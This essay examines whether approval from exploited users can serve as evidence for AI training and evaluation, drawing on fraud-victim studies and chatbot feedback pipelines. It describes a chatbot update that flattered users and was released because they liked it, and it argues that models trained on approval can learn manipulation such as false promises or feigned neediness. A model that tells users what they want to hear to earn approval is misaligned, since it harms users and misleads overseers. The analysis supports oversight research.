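# Can oversight trust the approval of exploited users? Evidence from fraud victims and conversational AI

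## What counts as user approval, and what is exploitation?

Endorsed exploitation is exploitation that the exploited person approves of while it is happening. Police see it when a scam victim defends the fraudster and tries to send him more money. It also matters for conversational AI (chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) because the companies that make these systems treat users' approval as evidence that a model is good and train new models to earn more of it. If exploited users approve of a harmful model, their approval could make it look like a good one.

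In Singapore, a 75-year-old woman sent about S$600,000 (roughly US$460,000) over three to four years to a man claiming to be Elon Musk. The Star's *Elon Musk ‘needed’ her to save his business* (2026) gives her daughters' account. The man found her on TikTok in 2022 and moved the conversation to WhatsApp, where the scammers used AI to impersonate Musk on video calls. He told her that his business was losing money and that he needed her help. She paid in small sums to avoid making the bank suspicious, and she talked to him in the middle of the night. She believed that he had introduced her to Donald Trump and Mark Zuckerberg and that she was helping to manage their finances. The money was the life savings she shared with her husband, who is 83 and needed heart surgery.

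In April 2025 she tried to send S$67,000 at once, and the bank raised the alarm. She rejected what the police and her family told her. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she would not show them her chats and planned to cancel her insurance policies to raise more money. The payments stopped only in July 2025, when the police restricted her bank accounts under a new law on scams. She then called an estate agent to sell the family home, and when her husband refused, she told him she wanted a divorce. Doctors diagnosed psychosis late that year, and in March 2026 she was still talking to "Musk".

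If someone had asked her in a satisfaction survey halfway through, in late 2023, whether he was pleasant to deal with and whether she wanted the contact to continue, she would almost certainly have given him top marks. She also kept coming back and kept paying. A product team would have been delighted with her ratings and her behavior. The fraud would have shown in her bank balance but not in her answers. Her case is extreme because of her illness, and it doesn't show how common such approval is.

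### How approval enters training

An approval signal is anything a user does that someone reads as a favourable verdict on a system. Some signals are opinions, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers shown side by side, or a survey score. Others are behaviour, such as a return visit or a payment. Product teams call the share of users who come back or keep paying "retention". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they got done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it says "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

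A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned from a vast body of writing how to continue text. Developers then use feedback to adjust it so that it answers people well. Companies now also use artificial training data built from written rules of conduct, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback remains central, and that most of it captures what people like in the short term.

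The usual procedure has three steps, which are unusually easy to see in a project at Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project trained a chatbot on reactions from its ordinary users.

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one, and hearts are concentrated in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and what the researchers call "AI bonding". The researchers assembled a million replies, labelling each 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, and raised the share of hearts to 10% so that there were enough to learn from. They chose hearts over other signals partly because hearts correlate with retention. When the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week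 were 8% higher.

Next they trained a preference model, which predicts what people will like. Their model took up to ten turns of conversation and a new reply, and estimated the probability *p* that the reply would get a heart. The training penalty is −log *p* for a reply that got a heart and −log(1 − *p*) for one that did not, so training moves the predictions toward what users did. When the data are choices between two answers, A and B, developers commonly give each answer a score *r* and set the probability that people prefer A to 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Equal scores then mean even odds, and if A leads by 2 points, people should choose it about 88% of the time.

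The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the developers' software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Meta's team generated four replies at a time and trained on the best. Developers seldom rely on a single score. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and weighted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three versions of the chatbot. The versions trained on hearts later earned more of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same process, with reward signals for whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users.

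This calculation doesn't include a user's reasons. A heart counts as 1 whether the user got good advice or was just told that his delusion is true. This could matter in practice, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs or decisions received thumbs-up at an above-average rate.

### How approval enters evaluation

Approval also helps companies decide which models to release to the public. In an A/B test, a company randomly splits some of its live users between two versions of a product and compares how they respond. Meta ran such a test on its three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. A preference model can also predict users' approval of a new version before any of them has seen it. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the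 rate of hearts from real users. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

In April 2025, OpenAI used user approval both to train an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and to decide whether to release it. The company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some of OpenAI's own testers thought the model felt off, but the company released it because users in the test had liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their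 interests. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to show this.

### What makes an exchange exploitative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. The word "unfair" matters because a chess player can exploit a hole in an opponent's defence without anyone objecting. Philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair. In one standard account, Alan Wertheimer (1996) defines a fair price as the price a thing would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market without lopsided information or undue pressure. At that price, neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's decision-making capacity or of special vulnerabilities in the other's situation. The Singapore case is clearly exploitation by this test, because the man could have sold the woman nothing if she had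 known who was on the line.

Read literally, the test covers deals that do not look unfair. Universities profit from knowing things their students do not, and someone who left her lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would. The size and source of the gap matter, and the clearest case of exploitation is a gap that one side created by lying. A chatbot company always knows more about its model than users do, but that alone does not show that it exploits them.

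Exploiting a product's users means taking unfair advantage of their vulnerability, false beliefs or attachment in a way that leaves them worse off than fair treatment would have. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hiker lost in the desert meets a man selling water at $1,000 a bottle. If she buys, she is better off than if she had never met him, but he exploits her because she is worse off than if he had treated her fairly. A lonely person with a manipulative companion app might likewise be better off than with no company but worse off than with an honest app.

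Users can be dissatisfied without being exploited. Han and colleagues noticed that users tend not to reward a refusal even when the chatbot is right to refuse, but a user annoyed by such a refusal has not been exploited. A bad bargain that a person makes knowingly is usually not exploitation either, although the hiker is exploited even though she knows exactly what she is paying and for what. People trade because they value things differently. If a seller would accept $50 for an old television and a buyer would pay up to $100, a price of $75 leaves each of them $25 better off, and neither valuation is the correct one. A neighbour who thinks the television is junk has no grounds for calling the buyer a victim, and an outsider who cannot see why anybody would pay for an AI friend has no grounds for calling someone who does a victim either.

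Philosophers disagree about whether exploitation must be intentional. Steiner (2017) argues in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice* that exploitation is a form of injustice and that people can therefore commit it unintentionally. Benjamin Ferguson adds the condition that the exploiter must believe, or ought to have believed, that his gains wrong the other party. Otherwise, Ferguson argues, nearly every transaction would count as exploitation, since few are perfectly fair, and we would blame people who could not have known which side got too much. Careless ignorance is still no excuse under this condition, so it covers a slaveholder who sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races but neglected plenty of evidence against it.

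On either view, a trained model can exploit people without planning to. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned approval before. If false promises or a show of neediness earn approval from confused or lonely people, the model will learn to produce them, even though no engineer asked for that. Steiner wouldn't accept the lack of intent as a defence, while Ferguson would ask about the company instead of the model, since the company collects the subscriptions and can look at the evidence.

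The April 2025 update is a fair test of the idea. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no scheme to hurt anyone, and OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. But Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at the company, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If she is right, Ferguson's condition may be met. Flattery alone would still not be exploitation, because the user has to be harmed. When one user asked ChatGPT, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", its reply that the idea had potential did that user no harm.

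### Deceived, attached and considered approval

How much a person's approval counts as evidence depends on what they know. A working distinction between deceived, attached and considered approval is useful, although people will move between them.

Deceived approval comes from someone who does not know the facts. The Star tells the story of Charlie (a pseudonym), a Singaporean in his 70s who put S$8,000, most of his savings, into a trading app on the advice of a "mentor" he had never met. A police officer spent more than two weeks trying to convince him that the app was fake, but Charlie thought he could not be losing money because the screen showed S$80,000 in profits. He lost his good opinion of the app in January 2026, when he tried to withdraw the money and could not.

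Attached approval comes from someone who half knows the facts but cannot give up what they approve of. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, users who still loved the model protested, Fortune (2026) reported. By the company's figures, 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. By then it was public knowledge that a version of the model had flattered its users. A protester who suspected that the praise was empty and that the long nights of chatting did her no good, but who could not face losing the model, would be giving attached approval.

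Approval is considered when the user knows the facts and accepts the drawbacks. A protester may have read the reports, may check anything important elsewhere, and may simply like a warmer tone. Someone who hasn't thought it through would press the same thumbs-up, so we can't tell from the protest alone how many protesters there were of each kind.

Considered approval deserves a good deal of respect. In 2020, OpenAI staff argued over whether Replika, an app for making AI friends, should keep using the company's technology, and some said adults should be free to do as they wanted. That argument is strong when a user understands what she is getting, because she knows better than any company what an evening's conversation is worth to her. But it doesn't settle every case, since the hiker in the desert also understands her bargain.

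The Singapore woman is harder to classify than she first appears. She believed the man was Elon Musk, so her approval rested on a deception. But Charlie changed his opinion once he accepted a single fact, while she kept her opinion even after her daughters and the police told her the facts. She also refused to let anyone see the chats, perhaps to protect a friend's privacy, or perhaps because some part of her did not want them read.

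## Do people who are being defrauded know it?

Most people who are being defrauded don't know it, at least while the fraud is still running. The best evidence comes from Operation Level Up, in which FBI agents telephone people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes to warn them. Agents notified 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The evidence is harder to interpret once a fraud is over, because many victims deny being defrauded when researchers ask, even though some of them know they were.

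### Calling people in the middle of a fraud

These frauds work much like the one that caught Charlie. The victim sends cryptocurrency to an address that the fraudster controls, and the payment is recorded on a public ledger. *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (Ward, 2025) describes how agents use these records to trace stolen money from where it ends up back to the people who sent it, and then phone them. The method can therefore find victims who have never complained. One of the agents, Julia MacBeth, said the callers have to "disrupt everything that they believe is true".

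The share of people who did not know they were being defrauded has barely changed since the operation began in January 2024. NBC6 reported a share of 76% among the first 4,323 people. By the end of June 2025, agents had notified 6,475 people, of whom 77% had not known, according to Justice Department figures summarised by the law firm Orrick (2025). The counts overlap, so they are not independent, but they suggest that the early figure was not due to chance. Agents have now notified more than 8,000 people.

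An FBI official told reporters that the victims were mostly tech-savvy and typically between 30 and 60. Agents stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings and a woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that the calls in 2025 saved victims about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 for each person notified.

The FBI's figure measures whether victims knew they were being defrauded, not whether they approved of the scheme. But someone about to sell her house to put more money into a scheme is unlikely to think badly of it.

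The 78% applies only to victims whom agents found while they were still involved. This group overrepresents people who are slow to notice the fraud, because someone who sees the truth usually stops paying. If one victim catches on after a week and another after a year, an agent is about fifty times as likely to find the second one still paying on a random day in that year. Cryptocurrency fraud also uses a fake balance to hide the loss, so its victims probably take longer to notice than people who pay for goods that never arrive. The figure presumably also relies on what people told an agent during an unexpected call, and some who had doubts may have preferred to say they'd had no idea.

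Victims who are still involved in a fraud are the right group for judging approval signals, though, because a product's ratings and return visits also come from its current users. Users who realized the product was exploiting them have mostly left.

### Asking known victims afterwards

Researchers can also ask people whom the police already know to be victims whether they have been defrauded. AARP, an American advocacy organisation for older people, has done this several times. AARP says that interviewers telephoned 723 victims and 1,509 members of the general public between May and August 2010 for a study it published in 2011. The victims' names came from law-enforcement lists, and their cases included investment cons, bogus business opportunities and fake lotteries. Only 37% of the victims over 55 acknowledged the fraud, compared with 56% of the younger ones, according to Senior Housing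 News' *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study*.

Even fewer, 25% of the older victims and 44% of the younger, said they had reported it to an authority, which is odd for people on police lists. Investigators may have found many of them through someone else's complaint or the fraudster's own records, or some victims may have denied both the fraud and having reported it.

The wording of the question could matter a good deal. Shadel and Pak tested this in *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud* (2007), while working for AARP. Shadel later co-wrote the 2011 study. They start from a 2003 AARP study in which interviewers asked victims whether they had ever lost more than $1,000 "in a consumer fraud or swindle". All of the victims had lost at least that much, yet only half of the lottery victims and 27% of the investment victims said yes.

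Shadel and Pak then surveyed 80 victims of lottery fraud and 80 victims of investment fraud, and worded the questions differently for each third of each group. All the questions below covered the previous three years.

| What the interviewer asked | Lottery victims who said yes | Investment victims who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did you feel you were the subject of a consumer fraud? | 56% | 20% |
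| Did you feel you were the victim of a major scam or swindle by telephone? | 36% | 19% |
| Did a caller try to cheat you with lies, and did you go along with it? | 14% | 11% |
| Did you pay a caller from an unfamiliar organisation to enter a lottery (or to make an investment)? | 16% | 23% |

Each wording went to fewer than thirty people in each group, so 56% means 15 people and 14% means four. The differences between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance. But none of the percentages was close to 100%, and all of them should have been, unless some victims' losses were more than three years old.

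These samples are biased too, because police lists favour frauds big enough to investigate. Victims of those frauds were more likely than most to learn that they had been defrauded, which should have raised acknowledgement rates. Most people on the lists also never answered. About 38% of the victims whom Shadel and Pak's interviewers contacted agreed to take part, compared with 16% of the general public. The real rates are even lower if the most ashamed victims were the most likely to refuse, but higher if those who refused had accepted what happened and moved on.

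### A survey as a test that misses people

Doctors call the share of sick people whom a test correctly picks out its sensitivity. The question "Have you been defrauded?" is a test too, and a list of known victims makes it possible to measure how many it misses:

sensitivity = victims who say yes ÷ all victims

A survey would find 37 of every 100 victims like the older ones in the 2011 study and miss the other 63, so each victim it finds represents about 2.7 victims. Among the younger victims, it would find 56 of every 100.

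In principle, dividing a survey's fraud rate by its sensitivity corrects for the victims it misses. Shadel and Pak did this with an international crime survey in which an average of 7.7% of people said someone had defrauded them in the past year. Since only half of the lottery victims in the 2003 study had acknowledged being defrauded, they doubled the figure to just over 15%. Using the 27% for investment victims instead would have given 28.5%. A sensitivity is only useful for people and frauds like those it was measured on, and most consumer fraud involves neither lotteries nor investments, so there is no strong reason to prefer either number.

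False alarms complicate the correction further. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are victims, that 37 of them say so, and that 2% of the other 900 wrongly think someone defrauded them. The survey then counts 37 + 18 = 55 victims, and dividing by 0.37 gives 149, which is far too many. The right formula subtracts the false-alarm rate *f* from both the observed rate and the sensitivity *s*:

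true rate = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*) = (5.5% − 2%) ÷ (37% − 2%) = 10%

A list of known victims can't supply *f*, because there is nobody on it who could raise a false alarm.

One person's no is only weak evidence that she isn't a victim. If 10% of people like her are victims, and the question has a sensitivity of 37% and no false alarms, her answer lowers the chance that she is a victim from 10% to 6.5%. If there was already good reason to worry, so that the chance was 50%, it falls to 39%. During a fraud, a no is even weaker evidence. Only 22% of the people the FBI notified in 2025 knew they were being defrauded, so a direct question could hardly have caught more than that. With a sensitivity of 22%, a no lowers the chance from 50% to 44%.

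Surveys miss a larger share of victims in some groups than in others, which distorts comparisons between them. If fraudsters had caught 10% of older people and 10% of younger people, a survey with the 2011 acknowledgement rates would find 3.7% and 5.6%, and younger people would look about 50% more likely to be victims. The same could happen when a company compares two versions of a product. Suppose version A exploits 100 users clumsily and 56% of them notice, while version B exploits 140 users with more skill and 37% notice. The company would hear from 56 users of A and about 52 users of B, and would conclude that B was slightly better.

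### Asking what people did

If people are this unreliable at judging whether they were defrauded, a survey can ask what they did and let researchers judge whether it was fraud. A survey for AARP did this in late 2020 with a sample drawn from a national panel. Interviewers described 26 common scams, calling them only "scenarios that are seen in the marketplace". The researchers counted the 1,085 people who had spent money as a result as having lost money to a scam. From the survey, AARP estimated that 33 million Americans, about one in six adults, had lost money this way.

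In spring 2022 AARP went back to 890 people who had disclosed such spending and asked them directly whether they had lost money to a scam during the period in question. Roughly 720 of them (81%) said they had not. If their earlier answers were right, the direct question identified only 19% of the victims.

Their earlier answers are weaker evidence than a police list because nobody had investigated these payments. The researchers inferred a scam from a person's description, and their list included charity appeals, weight-loss products and pain relief. Someone who bought a pain remedy and feels better may disagree with AARP that it was a scam, and may be right. Some donors may have given to a real charity whose appeal fit the description. AARP concluded that 20 million Americans may not be aware that they were victims, but that number probably includes some satisfied customers and some people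 who knew they had been defrauded and didn't want to say so.

Asking about conduct doesn't always get more victims to disclose fraud, either. The conduct question in the last row of Shadel and Pak's table did no better than asking victims whether they had been defrauded. Perhaps this is because victims still had to judge whether the caller's organisation was unfamiliar, and after weeks of friendly calls it no longer felt that way. AARP's scenarios avoided this problem, but nobody checked the answers against a list of known victims, so we can't tell how many victims didn't disclose fraud under either kind of question.

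Splitting the question in two worked best. In February 2007 Shadel and Pak surveyed 125 victims of two investment schemes that had together taken $200 million. The interviewer first asked whether they had ever made an investment that lost money. Those who said yes then heard several possible reasons and could choose more than one: the market fell, they were new to investing, it was just a bad investment, or someone misled or defrauded them. Of the 125 victims, 78 (62%) said that someone had misled or defrauded them, more than twice the rate any earlier wording had drawn from investment victims.

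Some of that improvement may have come from the sample, which was drawn from two very large frauds, and from the question, which covered a whole lifetime instead of three years. Still, 113 of the 125 reported a loss, and 35 of those did not attribute it to deception. A few may have been thinking of another investment, since most people who invest have lost money on something. Victims reported the loss more often than the deception, which favours outcome measures, meaning evidence of how a person is faring that doesn't depend on her opinion of whoever is dealing with her. Money lost is one such measure, and a victim who blames the market can still report it accurately.

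### Unaware, ashamed, forgetful or unconvinced

AARP's researchers suggested that people might deny a loss they had earlier described because they never realised it was a scam, had forgotten it, or were embarrassed. A person may also remember everything and disagree that it was fraud.

Victims could plausibly forget a small payment made some eighteen months earlier. Forgetting is much less plausible for the lottery and investment victims in the 2003 study, who had all lost at least $1,000, and it can't explain the findings from Operation Level Up, because those frauds were still going on.

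Some of the denials clearly arise because victims don't consider their loss fraud. AARP ran call centres where volunteers talked to fraud victims, and Shadel and Pak repeatedly heard the same explanations: the market had turned down, investing takes patience, you win some and you lose some. These people knew their money was gone, or at least that it had not come back yet, but they didn't believe anyone had stolen it. A deceived investor can keep thinking well of a fraudster even after the loss becomes apparent.

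An experiment with 3,000 American adults suggests that ignorance may not be the only reason victims don't report fraud in surveys. In *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization*, Beals (2014) asked everyone the same questions about fraud but changed what came before them. One group saw the title "Crime and Fraud in the United States" and first answered six questions about crimes such as robbery and assault. A control group saw only the title "Fraud in the United States". In the control group, 28% reported a fraud in the past year, compared with 24% in the crime group. For investment fraud, the figures were 14% and 8%.

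Beals assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have contained similar numbers of victims, and a title can't make anyone less aware of what happened to them. Some people must therefore have had an experience in mind that they would call fraud in one setting but not the other. Beals suspects that after questions about robbery, people reserved the word "fraud" for the most serious cases. Shame could also explain some of the results. Among people who placed themselves high on the social ladder, the estimated chance of reporting a fraud fell from 39% to 23%, and among those over 65 it fell from 22% to 12%. But among black respondents it rose from 26% to 33%, which neither explanation predicts. Beals had no list of known victims, and warns that the higher rate is not necessarily more accurate.

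Shadel and Pak's survey found stronger signs of concealment. Half of the lottery victims who heard one version of the question said that someone had sold or tried to sell them a lottery ticket that turned out to be fake, but only 14% said they had bought it or tried to. Everyone asked was a known victim of lottery fraud, so it looks as though many of them recognised the trick but told the interviewer they hadn't fallen for it. People on fraudsters' lists get a lot of calls, so they may instead have been thinking of one they turned down, but this would have to be true of a large share of the group.

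Nobody has cleanly separated these explanations, because that would require knowing what people privately believe. Timing seems to matter a good deal. While a fraud is running, most victims don't know about it. Afterwards, ignorance is mixed with shame and disagreement about what to call the experience, in proportions that no study has established. An ashamed victim who tells an interviewer that nothing happened would not have rated the fraudster highly that same day, but someone who still believed in the investment might well have. So AARP's finding does not mean that 63% of older victims approved of the people who robbed them. The FBI's figure is a better guide to what an approval signal would have recorded, though only for one kind of fraud.

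The remaining 22% in the FBI's figures are harder to interpret. Some had presumably worked out that they were being defrauded and stopped paying before an agent rang. Others may have known, or half known, and carried on, like the woman in Singapore. FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up* notes that victims don't always stop dealing with scammers even after reporting the scam.

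## Why do victims stay attached and keep paying?

Many victims keep paying because the fraud gives them something they value, often a relationship, and because the fraudster controls most of the evidence that would expose it. Each payment also makes leaving harder. Researchers have learned most about this from romance scams, in which a criminal courts someone online under a false identity and then asks for money.

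### How a romance scam holds people

*The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013) reports interviews, typically three to five hours long, with 20 people who had been through a romance scam. They were aged 38 to 71, and 14 were women. Sixteen had each lost between £300 and £240,000, and the other four had lost no money but still felt like victims. The false relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years.

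Whitty divides the scam into seven stages. The victim hopes to find an ideal partner (stage 1) and comes across a profile that fits (stage 2). In stage 3, grooming, the criminal writes to her morning and evening for weeks or months and draws out secrets she may never have told anyone. Stage 4 is the first serious request for money, which may start small or come as a sudden emergency. One woman sent more than £90,000 in a weekend after about a month of grooming. New crises follow in stage 5 until the victim runs out of money or learns the truth. In a few cases, the criminal then pressed the victim to perform sexual acts on a webcam (stage 6). In stage 7, the victim goes back to the same criminal or falls for a new one. Whitty writes that most victims whom the police had told about the scam went back, though she gives no count.

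Grooming seems to matter more than ignorance of scams. One man recognised a romance scam and broke off contact after two weeks, when his new match claimed to be in Nigeria and needed money. But he trusted another criminal, supposedly in Romania, who had waited more than a year before asking for anything.

Whitty borrows from gambling research the idea of a near win, a failure that comes close to success, such as a slot machine showing three lemons and an orange. Some researchers think near wins keep gamblers playing. In a romance scam, the victim pays for a plane ticket and then hears that her partner had an accident on the way to the airport. One victim, Pam (a pseudonym), dressed up and spent £50 on a trip to the airport to meet a man who did not exist. Such a failure should make the victim doubt the story, but it can feel like proof that the meeting is close. The idea fits the interviews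 well, but Whitty did not test whether victims who had more near wins stayed longer.

Victims also kept paying because of what they had already paid. Psychologists call this the sunk cost effect, and usually regard it as an error, since the money is gone whatever happens next. But most of Whitty's victims expected to get their money back, and on that assumption another payment can make sense. Suppose a woman has sent £20,000 and her partner says that £1,000 more will free his funds, so that he can repay everything. If she believes that he would then keep his word, she comes out ahead on average as long as the chance that he is genuine is above

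1,000 ÷ (20,000 + 1,000) = 4.8%

A victim could be 95% sure that the man she is paying is a fraud and still think another payment is worth making. If she has already sent £50,000, a 2% chance of getting it back can be enough reason to pay again. Her mistake is thinking that this payment will be the last.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, heard something similar from 17 victims of online fraud in China, aged 18 to 25. Most had lost far less than Whitty's victims. After large losses, some said they "had to believe" the fraudster, although they sometimes suspected he was lying. These victims also looked for information that would confirm their choice.

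Victims do check facts. Whitty's interviewees asked for boarding passes and official letters, and the criminals sent forgeries. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, so the criminal added a Nigerian ambassador to the story. The 24 romance-scam victims in Iran studied in *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues, 2026) also tried to verify identities across several platforms, and became certain only gradually.

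Whitty attributes the failure of all this checking to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A victim can relieve it by giving up the relationship or, much less painfully, by explaining away the evidence. Most of her interviewees said a friend or relative had told them during the scam that they were being duped, and they had dismissed the warning. She interviewed only 20 people, who were looking back knowing they had been scammed, so their accounts show how a scam can keep someone attached but not how often each mechanism operates.

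### Grief, denial and the second round

*The Online dating romance scam* (Whitty and Buchanan, 2015) used the same 20 interviews to study what happened to victims afterwards. Most found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money, however much money they had lost. Some described the relationship as therapeutic because they had been able to say anything without being judged.

Many victims could not separate the invented person from the criminal, even after the police told them that the criminal was of a different sex or race. Lucy could not imagine a criminal writing her such kind messages. Rose had kept the man's pictures in her house for a year. She accepted that it was a scam but still felt that he was real, so she tracked down the stranger in the stolen photographs and sent him unwelcome romantic emails.

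Two victims said they would pay to continue the relationship even though they knew it was not real. One was a heterosexual man, and the police had told him that he had been writing to a male criminal. Whitty and Buchanan interpret this willingness to pay as bargaining, a part of grief, which would make it attached approval. It could also be closer to considered approval, since people pay for novels about characters they know are invented. I would be more inclined to believe that if the man still wanted to continue the relationship a year later.

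In *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that psychological harm was more strongly linked to manipulation and betrayal than to the size of the loss alone. They also report that distress can prolong contact with the fraudster. They did not calculate a combined effect because the studies covered very different frauds and measured harm in different ways.

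All of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees went through denial, and some were still in denial when interviewed. Denial is common in grief because it protects people from a loss they can't yet bear. Bereaved people eventually accept the death, but after a romance scam the criminal is still around and benefits from keeping the victim in denial.

Many of the interviewees went through what Whitty and Buchanan call a second wave, in which the criminal, knowing that the victim had discovered the fraud, tried a new story. A "bank manager" told one man that his partner had died in a car crash on her way to the airport, and asked him to pay for the funeral. That story could only work on someone who still half believed she had existed. Another criminal posed as a police officer who had caught the fraudster and would return the money for a fee. A victim could fully accept that the romance was false and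 still fall for this, because she denied that her money was gone.

The interviews can't show that denial causes victims to lose money again. The criminals may have worked harder on some victims, causing both the denial and the new payments. But Martina, the victim who seemed to be coping best, had children who helped her separate the man she loved from the criminal who had invented him. Few of the others had such help. One had cut off a close friend for calling the relationship a scam, and was later too ashamed to admit that the friend had been right.

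*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) combined 50 studies into a crime script, a step-by-step account of how offenders carry out a crime. In one version of the ending, the scammer admits the scam but says he fell in love with the victim along the way. The relationship starts again, supposedly on an honest footing, and the scammer goes back to asking for money.

This happened to Vera, one of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees. Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency had told her about the scam and asked her to stop talking to the man. He then revealed that he was not who he had claimed to be, and she bought him a webcam so she could see him. When asked why she still spoke to him, she said first that she wanted her money back, then that she wanted to catch him, and finally that she cared about him, that he said he loved her, and that she would be alone without him. In later interviews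 she believed him and intended to send more money.

A confession works well because the criminal agrees with everything the police have said, which leaves nothing to argue about, and then offers his honesty as a new reason to trust him. By then Vera knew about the original deception, but she was probably still deceived about his feelings, which mattered most to her. Someone can therefore learn a lot about a fraud without reaching considered approval. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan list what scammers can do but don't measure how often they do it. Nobody has yet tested their script against real cases, and few of the studies behind it drew on offenders themselves.

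### Controlling the evidence

Investors usually judge an investment by its returns, so fraudsters make it look profitable. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (Acharya and Holz, 2024) analysed 2,570 accounts from victims of a fraud that combines a long friendship or courtship with a fake investment. The victim sees profits on a screen and can withdraw some money early on, but the withdrawals stop once she has put in much more. Of the 1,175 accounts that described the fraudster's methods, 320 mentioned fake investment platforms and 275 mentioned repeated fees for withdrawing money. Another 190 mentioned fake customer support, which meant that victims who became suspicious and asked for help were talking to the fraudsters.

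None of this is expensive to set up. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around these operations for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Most had been trafficked into the job. One interviewee had heard that a copy of a trading site cost little more than $200. The fraudsters often pay early withdrawals in real money to win the victim's trust.

A test withdrawal is a useful check only if a fake platform is likely to refuse it. Suppose a woman thinks a platform is equally likely to be genuine or fake. She assumes that a genuine platform always pays and that a fake one would pay one time in ten. When her money arrives, she should be 91% sure that the platform is genuine. But if fake platforms honour nine small withdrawals out of ten, the same payment should leave her only 53% sure. She has reasoned correctly from a false assumption about how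 often fake platforms pay, and receiving the money doesn't help her correct it.

Fraudsters also try to isolate victims from anyone who might object. They say that outsiders would not understand the relationship, or coach the victim on what to tell other people. Of the 1,280 victims who described emotional manipulation to Acharya and Holz's sources, 210 (16%) reported isolation. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers appear to have filed each account under only one of five kinds of manipulation. The counts for the five kinds add up to exactly 1,280.

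Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, studied 13,082 Reddit posts about scams against older people, many written by worried relatives. Isolation appeared in 14% of the posts about romance scams and coached deception in 3%. But relatives can only report coaching they have discovered, and victims who have been coached well reveal little.

Of the 3,979 posts that recorded how the older person reacted, 68% described resistance or continued involvement. In one, a grandfather dismissed a police warning by citing his bank's alerts about small withdrawals. On the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba, 42% of 1,057 posts about family confrontations described continued belief. People whose parents listen to them have less reason to ask strangers for help, so neither figure is a good estimate for victims in general. The researchers also used language models to label the posts, though they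 checked samples by hand. The comparison between frauds is more informative. On Reddit, resistance was more common in romance and investment scams than in phishing or scams that impersonate officials, which usually offer neither a companion nor a growing account balance.

### A crowd defending a fraud

A company with millions of users cannot assume that individual errors like these cancel out. They did not in Russia in 1994, when the investment company MMM claimed some 10 million shareholders. MMM was a pyramid scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. *Pyramids and Prophets* (Borenstein, 1999) describes how MMM announced its share prices, which always rose, several days in advance and honoured them for a while. The price rose from 1,600 roubles in February to 105,000 in late July. MMM then closed its offices, cut the price to 950 roubles and blamed the government.

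In August thousands of people queued for hours in the drizzle outside MMM, and The Independent's *Crook dupes Russians from his cell* reports that they had come to buy more. Some supporters went on hunger strike for the company's jailed founder, Sergei Mavrodi. The Moscow Times' *Adulation for MMM* reprinted an advertisement from a Moscow newspaper, a shareholder's letter that wished the company success and promised to vote for Mavrodi as president. At the end of October, with investors' support, he won a seat in parliament.

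Two days later Mavrodi stopped buying back shares, and the crowd threw bottles at the company's headquarters. According to The Moscow Times' *Furious Investors Turn on Mavrodi*, it was the first time since the collapse that investors had directed their anger at him rather than the state. Some people queued to buy his new tickets that same day. When Mavrodi left prison many years later, pensioners welcomed him and said he would have paid them if the government had not interfered.

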